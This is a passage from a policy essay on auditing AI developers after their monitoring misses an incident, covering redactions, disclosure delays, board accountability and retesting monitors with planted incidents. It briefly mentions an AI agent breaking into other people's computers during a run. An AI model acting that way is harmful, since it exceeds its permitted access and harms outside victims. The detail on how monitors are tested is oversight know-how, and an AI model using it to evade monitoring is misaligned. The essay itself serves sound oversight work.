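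Her objection is weaker for missed detections. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to establish whether staff opened an alert at 3 a.m. The evidence should also be easier to publish. A rival developer learns little about training better models from knowing that one person staffed a night shift. Attackers could learn something from a description of what the monitors missed, but mostly before the developer fixes the gap.

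A contract for this kind of audit could therefore allow much narrower redactions than Anthropic had in November. The developer could remove:

- the design of its models and details of how it trains them;
- the names of junior staff;
- technical details of a weakness, until the repair is complete.

It couldn't remove the dates of the incident, the number of alerts, how long each one waited, whether anybody read it, or what the auditor thinks went wrong. OpenAI's 2025 contracts already ended confidentiality after two years for information other than trade secrets. The limit should be much shorter for a weakness in monitoring.

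OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. This is normal in computer security, where researchers often give a company 90 days. The delay needs a fixed end, because a developer that can block publication until its repair is finished may keep saying it needs more time. Meanwhile, the auditor could immediately publish the dates and the fact that the developer missed its target, and hold back only the details that would help an attacker.

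### Who has to act on the findings

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes among its conditions for success that findings influence actual decisions. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee who is responsible for safety formally accountable for reviewing each recommendation. Naming one person makes it harder for the monitoring and security teams to leave a repair to each other. If that person supervised the team that missed the incident, someone else should review the recommendations.

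The next step up is the board or, at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation's board, and can take disputes over access and redactions to that committee. This is one of the best terms in the agreements, because the developer's managers can't keep a finding from the directors by calling it confidential.

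It is unclear how independent those directors are. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. Transluce describes the committee itself as independent. Even if its members take safety seriously, any who also have duties to investors would face an awkward choice if an auditor recommended halting a profitable model's release.

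Charnock and colleagues would turn to government only as a last resort. That makes sense for a badly designed alert queue, but when an agent has broken into somebody else's computers, the auditor shouldn't have to wait for two internal bodies to fail before going to government. The victim has no seat on either body, and a regulator may be able to warn other companies that the same agents could have attacked.

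The developer should then publish a response. Charnock and colleagues want it to say which recommendations the developer will adopt and how, with periodic progress reports. For a missed detection target, the response should also describe each repair specifically enough for an auditor to check, give a date for it, and explain why the developer rejects any recommendation.

### Measuring again before the audit closes

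A repair is finished when monitoring passes the test it failed. Suppose the target is to recognise at least 90% of incidents within 24 hours. After the repair, the auditor plants $n$ new incidents. If monitoring catches a share $p$ of such incidents in time, and the tests are independent, it passes all $n$ tests with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.9$, this probability falls below 5% once $n$ reaches 29, so 29 passes in a row are fairly strong evidence that the true share is above 90%.

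Good monitoring would often fail that standard too. A system that catches 98% of incidents in time would pass all 29 tests only about 56% of the time. If the auditor plants 46 incidents and allows one failure, that system's chance of passing rises to about 77%, while a system that catches only 90% still has less than a 5% chance. The extra 17 tests are probably worthwhile, because failing a good system keeps auditors working on a problem the developer has already solved.

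The tests must not copy the incident that caused the audit, because the developer will have adjusted its monitors to catch it. They should also test the people who failed to act. For example, to test OpenAI's new rule on pausing runs after an alert, the auditor should plant a convincing alert during a cybersecurity test, preferably at night. If nobody stops the run, the audit stays open.
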